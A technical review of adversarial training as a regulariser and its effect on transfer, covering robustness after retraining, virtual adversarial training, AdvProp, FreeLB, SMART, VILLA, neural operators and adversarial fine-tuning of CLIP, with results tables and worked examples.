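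The absolute results are the paper's best evidence, because they show that a regulariser can improve transfer without an adversary. But they cover only two pairs of datasets, both with small target images. A regulariser that helps on CIFAR-10 could easily hurt on sharp photographs, as large adversarial budgets did. The plots also compare each regulariser at several strengths with a single adversarially trained network, and a different budget might have raised that network's accuracy.

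### What a defender of robustness can reply

Salman and colleagues had already proposed that robustness helps transfer and lower source accuracy hurts it. If so, robustness and transfer could correlate negatively when the regularisation also changes source accuracy. The right comparison is between networks with equal source accuracy but different robustness. Subtracting source accuracy doesn't control for it, because subtraction assumes that a one-point change in ImageNet accuracy changes CIFAR-10 accuracy by exactly one point.

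Xu and colleagues varied the regularisation of networks that had no adversarial training, so their correlations describe only differences in the robustness that networks have after ordinary training. The effect of a small loss of robustness in such networks may have little to do with the effect of a large gain from PGD training.

Regularisation can improve transfer without being the reason adversarial training does. More source data and better architectures also improve transfer, but that doesn't show that adversarial training works in the same way as either. Regularisation is also a broad category. It would include training on Stylized ImageNet, which Salman and colleagues found less useful for transfer than adversarial training. An explanation has to identify which restriction on the model helps, and a restriction on sensitivity to small changes is hard to distinguish from robustness.

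The robustness view has trouble explaining Salman and colleagues' results at the largest budgets, where more robustness came with worse transfer. The loss of source accuracy could account for this, but in their networks more robustness nearly always came with lower source accuracy, so almost any transfer result would fit that explanation. A better test would be to train one group of networks adversarially and another with a Jacobian penalty or blurring, match them for source accuracy, and compare their absolute accuracy on both blurred and sharp target images. If the less robust networks transferred just as well, robustness would explain little of the improvement in transfer.

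### Robustness after retraining

The opposite question is whether a robust network stays robust when someone adapts it to a new task using only clean images. Shafahi and colleagues first tested this without changing the task. They took Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, which has 17 blocks, reset its last few blocks to random weights and retrained those blocks on clean CIFAR-10 images. They repeated this with more and more blocks.

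Before retraining, the network's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Retraining only the final layers left it at about 46%, but retraining more blocks reduced it to about 2% and eventually to zero. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack started at 22.8%, rose to nearly 25% and then fell almost to zero. Since the task stayed the same, ordinary training alone was enough to remove the robustness.

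*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that refitting only the linear classifier of a robust network on clean images can noticeably improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness by even more. The robustness of a frozen representation therefore depends on the classifier fitted to it. Some combinations of features are easier to attack than others, and training on clean images doesn't penalise a classifier for using them.

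Frozen features keep some robustness on a new task. The table shows how Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50s performed under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 5/255. The transferred networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet, and then only their final layer was refitted, using clean CIFAR images. The others were adversarially trained directly on enlarged CIFAR images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
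|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transferred | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained directly | 82.0% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transferred | 68.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, trained directly | 59.9% | 29.5% |

An ordinary ImageNet network transferred in the same way had less than 0.1% accuracy under attack. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 network kept most of the source network's robust accuracy, which was about 27% on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. Under attack, the source network kept 46% of its clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 network kept only 26%.

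### Keeping the old features while learning new ones

Shafahi and colleagues also tried to preserve robustness while retraining every layer. They penalised, with strength λ, the distance between the retrained network's representation of each image and the robust source network's. The source network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, the target task was CIFAR-10, and the attack budget was 8/255.

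| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| All layers, λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| All layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| All layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| All layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen robust features | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Frozen ordinary features | 83.1% | 0.0% |

With λ = 0.005 the network was as robust as the one with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images. So part of the clean accuracy lost by freezing robust features can be recovered without losing robustness. But raising clean accuracy much beyond 80% meant losing most of the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues note that their method can nearly match the clean accuracy of frozen ordinary features. An ordinary network with all its layers retrained would be a fairer comparison, and would probably be more accurate.

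### Robustness to weather, blur and noise

Robustness can be tested with image corruptions as well as attacks. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, used 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, and measured the percentage of its clean score that each network lost. They took four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and retrained each whole network for object detection and for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class.

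On ImageNet, the network with a budget of 0.1 had the highest clean accuracy and lost the least under corruption. After transfer, it still had the best clean scores but lost the largest percentage under corruption. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer, because the robustness ranking on ImageNet did not hold after transfer.

Their results can be read more favourably, since the networks with larger budgets lost a smaller percentage on the new tasks. But percentage loss has a similar weakness to relative transfer. Suppose one detector falls from 40 to 24 and another from 35 to 22. The second loses 37% instead of 40%, but the first is still better on corrupted images. The tests also didn't include adversarial attacks, so they don't measure how much adversarial robustness survived.

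Yamada and Otani also tested ResNet-50s that had learned to handle corruptions by training on distorted images, without an adversary. With frozen features, noise cut an ordinary network's detection score by 36%, but cut the score of one of these networks by only 16%. The advantage disappeared when they retrained every layer on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network lost the least. In a separate experiment, a smaller learning rate during retraining reduced the percentage lost under corruption but also lowered the clean score. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their penalty, in which a network that changes less keeps more robustness but adapts less.

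### Vulnerability in self-supervised encoders

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* extends the question to networks that never had adversarial training. It compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one to test whether the encoders that lose the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also lose the most on new tasks. Some of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, while universal attacks apply one perturbation to every image. The table gives the correlation between the percentage losses on ImageNet and on the new tasks.

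| Attack | Frozen features | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| One perturbation for all images | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With frozen features, the losses on ImageNet predict the losses on new tasks well. After retraining, they still do for universal attacks but seem to predict little for image-by-image attacks, where the correlation is 0.36. The study suggests that universal attacks exploit weaknesses built more deeply into the network. With only eight encoders, however, the true correlation for image-by-image attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.85, so the difference between the attacks could be much smaller than it appears.

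Retraining made these encoders less vulnerable on average. Image-by-image attacks removed 60% of their accuracy with frozen features and 49% after retraining. Retraining destroyed robustness in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, but their networks were much more robust to begin with. The parts added for a new task also affect vulnerability. On one segmentation dataset, attacks removed between 73% and 78% of every encoder's score, even with the encoder frozen, so differences in robustness on ImageNet had almost no effect there.

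Salman and colleagues' best adversarially trained networks were still three points ahead on CIFAR-100 after full-network transfer, even though retraining on clean images had probably removed most of their resistance to attack. If robustness contributed to that lead, it did so by shaping the weights from which retraining started. Xu and colleagues show that other regularisers can also produce useful features without making the source network robust, but they have so far shown this only for small, low-resolution target images.

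## Methods that use perturbations to raise ordinary accuracy

Several training methods use adversarial perturbations only to regularise, and their designers judge them by accuracy on ordinary inputs. These methods usually raise that accuracy, by about a point when there are plenty of labelled examples and sometimes by several points when there are few. The best perturbation budget varies greatly between methods. For images, random noise gives much of the same gain, but the main papers on text didn't compare their methods with noise.

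### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training, the label-free variant from Miyato and colleagues, looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For each training input, the method works like this:

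1. Compute the model's class probabilities for the input and hold them fixed.
2. Move the input a tiny distance in a random direction.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the new and the stored probabilities with respect to the input.
4. Rescale this gradient to length ε and add it to the original input.
5. Compute the divergence at this perturbed input, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the weights. If the input has no label, the divergence is the only loss.

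The random move in step 2 is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original input, so its gradient there is also zero. Close to the input, the divergence is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is given by a matrix H. A short way along a random direction d, the gradient is proportional to Hd, and multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction in which the bowl is steepest. Repeating steps 2 and 3 would find that direction more exactly, but it did not lower the test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18% with one pass, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Training takes at most about three times the usual computation.

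For small ε, the penalty is

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$$

where p(x) is the model's prediction and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the steepest direction. Suppose a two-class model has weights 3 and 4 and gives an input a probability of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08) or its opposite. It moves the probability to 0.62 or 0.38, and the divergence is 0.031. Doubling ε roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.12. If the model had instead been 99% sure of its answer, the divergence at ε = 0.1 would be only about a twentieth as large.

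The penalty therefore acts mainly on inputs near the boundary between classes and moves the boundary away from them, which is why unlabelled data help. In a demonstration with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the boundary initially ran through the clusters, and training pushed it into the gaps between them.

### How much random noise achieves

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with the same penalty but a random perturbation, which amounts to skipping steps 2 and 3. The table gives test error in per cent. The methods in the last three rows also use the training images without their labels.

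| Task | Labels | Ordinary training | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

With all the labels, noise achieved roughly half of the improvement, much more than the linear theory suggests for noise of the same length. But on MNIST Miyato and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the noise could be longer. Noise penalises the average curvature over all d input coordinates, whereas virtual adversarial training penalises the largest curvature. In the two-class linear example, where only one direction matters, noise would give the same average penalty if it were √d times as long, or 28 times for an MNIST digit. A deep network probably behaves differently over such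 a distance, which may be why tuned noise still doesn't match virtual adversarial training.

Noise also makes the weight updates more erratic, because each random direction gives a different gradient. Miyato and colleagues tested whether this explained the higher error by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update and tuning the weight of the penalty. Noise still did worse, so the direction itself seems to matter.

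On MNIST, adversarial training that uses the true labels had an error of 0.71% with an ℓ2 budget and 0.79% with an ℓ∞ budget, both slightly higher than without labels.

The best perturbation budget, ε, could be very large. On CIFAR-10 with few labels, accuracy was highest at an ε that produced images Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". Accuracy fell at larger budgets, probably because the model then had to keep its predictions constant over images that no longer looked natural. Networks trained with this method were also much more robust to virtual adversarial perturbations than ordinary networks, so these experiments don't separate robustness from regularisation.

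### AdvProp and its separate statistics

These gains came on small datasets or with few labels. On the full ImageNet dataset, earlier adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that this happened because training mixed clean and adversarial images, whose statistics differ too much.

They first trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks numbered B0 to B7 in order of size, on perturbed ImageNet photographs for 175 passes and then on clean ones. This is much like full-network transfer with ImageNet as both source and target. B3 reached 78.2% accuracy when trained only on perturbed photographs and 81.5% when it finished on clean ones, just below the 81.7% from ordinary training. The much larger B7 did improve with the two-stage training, reaching 84.8% compared with 84.5% from ordinary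 training.

Their main method, AdvProp, uses both kinds of image throughout, but changes how the network normalises them. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a signal's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a signal averages 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones. In an evenly mixed batch it averages 2, so the network learns to subtract 2, which is wrong for the clean images it will meet in use. AdvProp avoids this by keeping two sets of normalisation layers:

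1. Take a batch of clean images and perturb them with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main layers, and the perturbed images with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, nearly all of which the two kinds of image share.
4. After training, throw the auxiliary layers away.

The table compares three ways of training B7. Both adversarial methods use an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, and its score is an error measure, so lower is better. The other scores are accuracies in per cent. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard to classify.

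| Test | Ordinary | Mixed, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

AdvProp improved on ordinary training by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized ImageNet. Mixing in perturbed images alone accounted for 0.6 of the 0.7 points on ImageNet, but the separate normalisation layers mattered more on the other three test sets. They also mattered more for ResNets. With shared normalisation, perturbed images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points and a ResNet-200's by 1.4, whereas AdvProp raised them by 0.4 and 0.8.

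To check their explanation, Xie and colleagues tested the finished networks on clean images using the auxiliary layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but by only 1.9 for B7, so the larger network seems to represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. This is consistent with B7 benefiting less from separate layers. Network size can't fully explain the difference, though, since even the large ResNet-200 did badly with shared layers.

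AdvProp also poses a problem for the view that robustness itself improves accuracy. The attacks during training target the network with its auxiliary layers, but the network used after training has the main layers, and the training objective does not require that network to resist attacks. The shared weights could still learn something useful from the perturbed images, and the results on corrupted photographs suggest that they do.

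### The budget and the size of the network

Smaller networks were most accurate with smaller perturbation budgets. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for AdvProp at four ℓ∞ budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 77.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
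| 4 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

A budget of 1 slightly raised B0's accuracy, and a budget of 4 slightly lowered it. B7's accuracy rose slightly as the budget increased, reaching 85.3% at a budget of 6. With shared normalisation, raising the budget from 4 to 6 lowered B7's accuracy from 85.1% to 85.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. This is plausible and fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks failed to learn under PGD training. But most of these differences are only one or two tenths of a point, so the pattern across sizes is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

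The exact limit on perturbation size may not matter much. When Xie and colleagues removed the projection step, five PGD steps of size 1 could change a pixel value by well over the usual limit of 4. B7 still reached 85.3% accuracy, and B3 was as accurate as it was with ordinary training.

AdvProp also improved large networks more than AutoAugment, a standard form of data augmentation that distorts training images by operations such as rotation and shearing. On B7, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 0.5 points over basic preprocessing, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. On B0, AutoAugment raised it by 0.5 points and AdvProp by 0.3, and combining them gained no more than AdvProp alone.

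### What AdvProp costs

With K attack steps, AdvProp needs K passes through the network to perturb each image, one to train on the perturbed image and one to train on the clean image. With the usual five steps, it therefore takes seven times as much compute as ordinary training. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the benefit remains when the compute is kept at the ordinary level. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50.

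| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps, shortened | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, 1 step, shortened | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

The shortened versions trained for only 15 or 35 epochs rather than 105, and both did worse than ordinary training. Fast AdvProp instead saves computation by perturbing only a fraction of each batch (20% in one test), taking a single attack step, and using the pass that computes the attack to help train the weights as well. It also shortens training slightly to offset the remaining extra computation. This method raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

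A fairer test of full AdvProp would give ordinary training the same extra computation, either by training the ordinary network for three or seven times as long or by training a larger one. Until someone does this, we can't say whether perturbations are the best use of the extra computation.

The single-step version had higher clean accuracy than the five-step version but did worse on corrupted images. This suggests that resistance to perturbations did not cause the gain in clean accuracy. If it had, we would expect training with the stronger five-step attack to do better on both.

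### Perturbing words that nobody could type

Unlike an image, a word can't change by a tiny amount. Replacing one word with another may change what a sentence means, and there is no simple rule for which replacements preserve the meaning. Researchers therefore perturb word embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words inside a language model. As in the 2016 experiments of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, the perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any text an attacker could type.

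Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used this approach to adapt pretrained language models to new tasks. Their models included BERT and RoBERTa, which learned from large amounts of text by predicting hidden words. FreeLB works as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the sentence's embeddings.
2. Compute the loss. A single backward pass gives its gradients with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
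3. Save the weight gradient. Move the perturbation a short way along its own gradient, and shrink it if its ℓ2 length exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of K times, then update the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

PGD training uses only the weight gradients from the final perturbation and discards those from earlier steps. FreeLB uses the gradients from all K steps, as though each sentence appeared K times in the batch with different perturbations. When a model uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, FreeLB keeps the same units off for all K steps so that every step attacks the same network. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, this raised the score from 69.3 to 71.1.

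CoLA belongs to GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The table shows RoBERTa-large's median scores on the development data of eight of them, and the best ε for each. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100 for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracy in per cent for the others.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 0.15 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 0.4 |
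| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 0.6 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 0.15 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 0.45 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 0.2 |

The two large gains were on small datasets, RTE and CoLA, as one would expect of a regulariser. The best ε shows no clear relation to dataset size. Zhu and colleagues report only the best ε for each task, so we can't tell how quickly accuracy falls on either side of it.

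The FreeLB team also tuned the step size and the number of steps for each task, which may have inflated the development scores. On GLUE's hidden test data, FreeLB raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models from 88.5 to 88.8. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it scored 1.25 points higher on the development data than the team's own ordinary RoBERTa. But another team's ordinary RoBERTa was only 0.4 points behind FreeLB on the development data and 0.1 behind on the test data.

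The FreeLB paper does not compare the method with training on random noise. This comparison matters more for FreeLB than for most methods, because the first of its K gradients comes from a purely random perturbation, typically about 58% of ε in length. On four of the eight tasks K was 2, so half of the training signal came from noise and the other half from noise plus a single attack step. Training on noise alone could plausibly achieve much of the gain.

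Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by how much the worst perturbation they could find raised the loss on correctly classified sentences. The table gives the median increase, in ten-thousandths, after each model's score.

| Task | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.7 (5.1) | 87.4 (4.7) | 89.2 (3.0) |
| CoLA | 69.9 (6.1) | 70.8 (128.2) | 71.4 (1.4) |
| MRPC | 91.7 (102) | 91.2 (57) | 91.2 (36) |

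They conclude that greater robustness goes with better generalisation. The results on RTE fit that conclusion, but those on the other two tasks fit it less well. On CoLA, the PGD model was far less robust than the ordinary one by this measure, yet scored higher. On MRPC, FreeLB was the most robust, but the ordinary model scored highest. The rise in loss varied greatly from sentence to sentence, so these medians are only a rough guide.

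### SMART and the benefit without an adversary

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied virtual adversarial training to the same kind of model, with a symmetric version of the KL divergence and an ℓ∞ budget:

$$\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a sentence's embeddings. SMART starts from slight random noise, takes one attack step, and adds the result to the ordinary loss with a weight of 1, 3 or 5. A second penalty, which involves no adversary, discourages each update from moving the model's predictions too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions.

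Jiang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn from a BERT-base model. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the development data.

| Training | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Both penalties | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Update penalty only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

On RTE, SMART gained 7.7 points. The update penalty alone gained 7.3, and the adversarial penalty alone gained as much, so either could prevent nearly all of the overfitting. This is good evidence that a large gain on a small dataset needn't depend on adversarial perturbations. On MNLI, which has about 150 times as many examples, the adversarial penalty contributed more, gaining 0.9 of the 1.1 points on its own.

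Training on several related language tasks at once raised RTE accuracy to 79.1% without either penalty, more than SMART achieved. Adding SMART to such a model improved accuracy slightly. After fine-tuning on 549 examples from SNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the multi-task model scored 82.1% without SMART and 82.7% with it. With all 549,367 examples, the scores were 91.5% and 91.6%.

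SMART changed each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001. RoBERTa-large gives each word or part of a word 1,024 numbers, so for a sentence of 100 such pieces, SMART's longest possible perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.0032. FreeLB's budgets for the same model were roughly 50 to 190 times as large. SMART still beat FreeLB on six of the eight tasks with that model, including RTE, where it scored 92.0% against FreeLB's 88.1%.

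It is surprising that such small perturbations have any effect. In the formula for virtual adversarial training, the penalty shrinks with the square of ε, and a weight of 5 offsets very little of this. Either the models are extremely sensitive to perturbations of some sentences, or part of the measured benefit has another source. Jiang and colleagues used a single ε throughout. Trying several values, and replacing the attack step with noise of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations.

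### Images with text

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to models that take an image and a text together. Its method, VILLA, combines FreeLB's way of reusing gradients with a symmetric KL penalty like SMART's. An object detector first turns each region of the image into a vector. VILLA then perturbs either these vectors or the word embeddings, but not both at once. Like FreeLB and SMART, it never produces an altered image or sentence.

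Unlike those two methods, VILLA also uses perturbations during pretraining, when the model learns general tasks such as filling in hidden words and matching pictures with captions. Gan and colleagues expected the benefit to carry over to every later task. They applied VILLA to UNITER, replacing the last 75,000 of the large version's 500,000 pretraining steps with adversarial ones. They then fine-tuned the model adversarially on each task. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 74.9% on questions about images, and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a harder test of commonsense reasoning about images.

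This is more relevant to transferable representations than anything in FreeLB or SMART. However, the headline figures come from using both adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a better representation. The number of pretraining steps stayed the same, but each adversarial step took more computation.

### Do the gains last?

All of these language results are old. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa-large, with 356 million, are very small by current standards. In late 2019, SMART combined with multi-task training scored 89.9 on GLUE, just ahead of the 89.7 of T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. That was impressive at the time, but it doesn't show whether a far larger model trained on far more text still overfits in a way that perturbations can fix.

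*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a less favourable result for FreeLB, though also on a fairly small model. It describes a competition system for judging the logic of an argument regardless of its content. With the base version of the multilingual model mDeBERTaV3, FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a penalty based on KL divergence that takes less compute. The FreeLB version also included a squared-error term that the other lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FreeLB. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to the large version because the extra passes took too long, a problem that would be worse with larger models.

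In Elimadi's 2026 experiments with GPT-2 Small, perturbing the word vectors left accuracy on one task almost unchanged and clearly lowered the score on another. Neither result establishes what would happen with current language models or with the embedding models that people now use for search.

### When the correct answer moves

All the methods so far assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct answer, or at least the right prediction. In linear regression this assumption is false and makes adversarial training shrink the weights too much. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (first posted 2025, revised 2026), Sun studied a case where recomputing the answer can avoid this problem.

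A neural operator is a network that imitates a numerical solver for a differential equation. In the Darcy Flow problem, for example, it receives a map of how easily fluid passes through a material and predicts the resulting steady state. The solver is slow but reliable, so it can supply the correct answer for any perturbed map. Sun compared three losses for choosing the perturbation:

- The first is the change in the network's own output.
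- The second is the distance from the network's new output to the solver's answer for the original input.
- The third is the distance from the network's new output to the solver's answer for the perturbed input.

Suppose the correct output is 2x, the network predicts 1.8x, and x = 1 can move by up to 0.1. The second loss is largest at x = 0.9, where the network's output is 0.38 away from 2, the correct output at x = 1. But the network's real error at x = 0.9 is only 0.18, less than its error of 0.2 at x = 1. The third loss is largest at x = 1.1, where the real error is 0.22. If the network is exactly right, the third loss is zero everywhere, but the second still gives an error of 0.2.

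On Darcy Flow, the budget limits how many cells of the map may change, rather than the norm of the change. Training with the third loss gave the lowest error on separate data whose inputs came from shifted distributions, but not on the original test data. Sun attributes the loss of ordinary accuracy to training only on perturbed maps. If that is right, mixing in the original maps, as AdvProp does with clean images, might recover some of that accuracy.

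Random perturbations gave mixed results. The table shows how much an attack raised each trained network's error on Darcy Flow and on Burgers, a simple equation for fluid motion. Lower is better, and the two columns use different units.

| Training | Burgers | Darcy Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Random perturbation, original answer | 42.8 | 3.7 |
| Random perturbation, recomputed answer | 8.0 | 4.8 |
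| Third loss | 3.1 | 1.7 |

On Burgers, keeping the original answer made the network more than four times as vulnerable as ordinary training did, while recomputing it gave a small improvement. On Darcy Flow, keeping the original answer did not have this effect. The third loss produced the most robust network on both problems and the lowest error on shifted Burgers data. Random perturbations with recomputed answers did well on the shifted data early in training but later overfitted, because their distribution stayed fixed while the network's weak points changed.

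For a third equation, Navier–Stokes, computing limits allowed only six rounds of training with the third loss. Error fell on 364 of 402 shifted datasets in one selected group. That group came from a pool of 482, of which 366 improved, so nearly all of the 80 excluded datasets got worse. In the broadest pool, 1,015 of 1,442 improved. Sun trained and tested on the same equation in every case, so the gains apply to new inputs and not to transfer between equations.

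## Adversarial fine-tuning of encoders that are already trained

Large image encoders are now usually trained once, without adversarial examples, and adapted later. Adding adversarial training at that later stage makes them much harder to attack, but it nearly always lowers their clean accuracy on new tasks, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Most researchers aim for robustness and try to limit the loss of clean accuracy. They rarely ask whether perturbations could improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

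Adversarial fine-tuning is attractive mainly because it takes far less computation than training adversarially from the start, the approach used for ΔCLIP. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an existing CLIP model robust with about 0.2% of the computation used to train it.

### Two targets for a perturbed image

CLIP maps an image x to a vector φ(x) and a class description t, such as "a photo of a dog", to a vector ψ(t). It measures how well they match by cosine similarity. The two main methods of adversarial fine-tuning change only the image encoder φ. Both use PGD to find the worst perturbed image z within an ℓ∞ budget, but they train the encoder towards different targets.

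TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) came first and uses class labels. For a photograph of class y, its loss is

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This is standard adversarial training on ImageNet, with the text vectors of the 1,000 classes as a fixed final layer.

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which needs no labels. It pulls the vector of the perturbed image towards the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image:

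$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

They identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss involves only ImageNet's classes, so nothing in it preserves the distinctions between other classes. If ImageNet puts two models of car in one class, for example, training can merge their vectors without increasing the loss. The loss also compares vectors by their cosine, which ignores length. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves its cosine with any other vector unchanged, but a language model that takes the encoder's raw output would receive a quite different input.

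FARE constrains the whole vector. Because the clean image is within the budget, the squared distance between its old and new vectors can't exceed the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that moving a vector by a distance D changes its cosine with any text vector by at most 2D/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the old or new vector, whichever is longer.

This guarantee is useful only when D is very small. Suppose ℓ is 10 and the two leading classes have cosines of 0.27 and 0.25. A movement of 1 could change each cosine by 0.2, more than enough to reverse their order. The bound rules out a reversal only if D is below 0.05.

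### Clean accuracy at each budget

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, for two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. They then tested it on 13 other datasets without further training. The table shows the average accuracy and the accuracy on six of those datasets, in per cent. All rows except the last are for clean images.

| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
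|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used for fine-tuning) | 74.9 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Average of 13 other datasets | 73.1 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 84.7 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 76.1 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 63.8 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
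| Average of 13 under attack, 4/255 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

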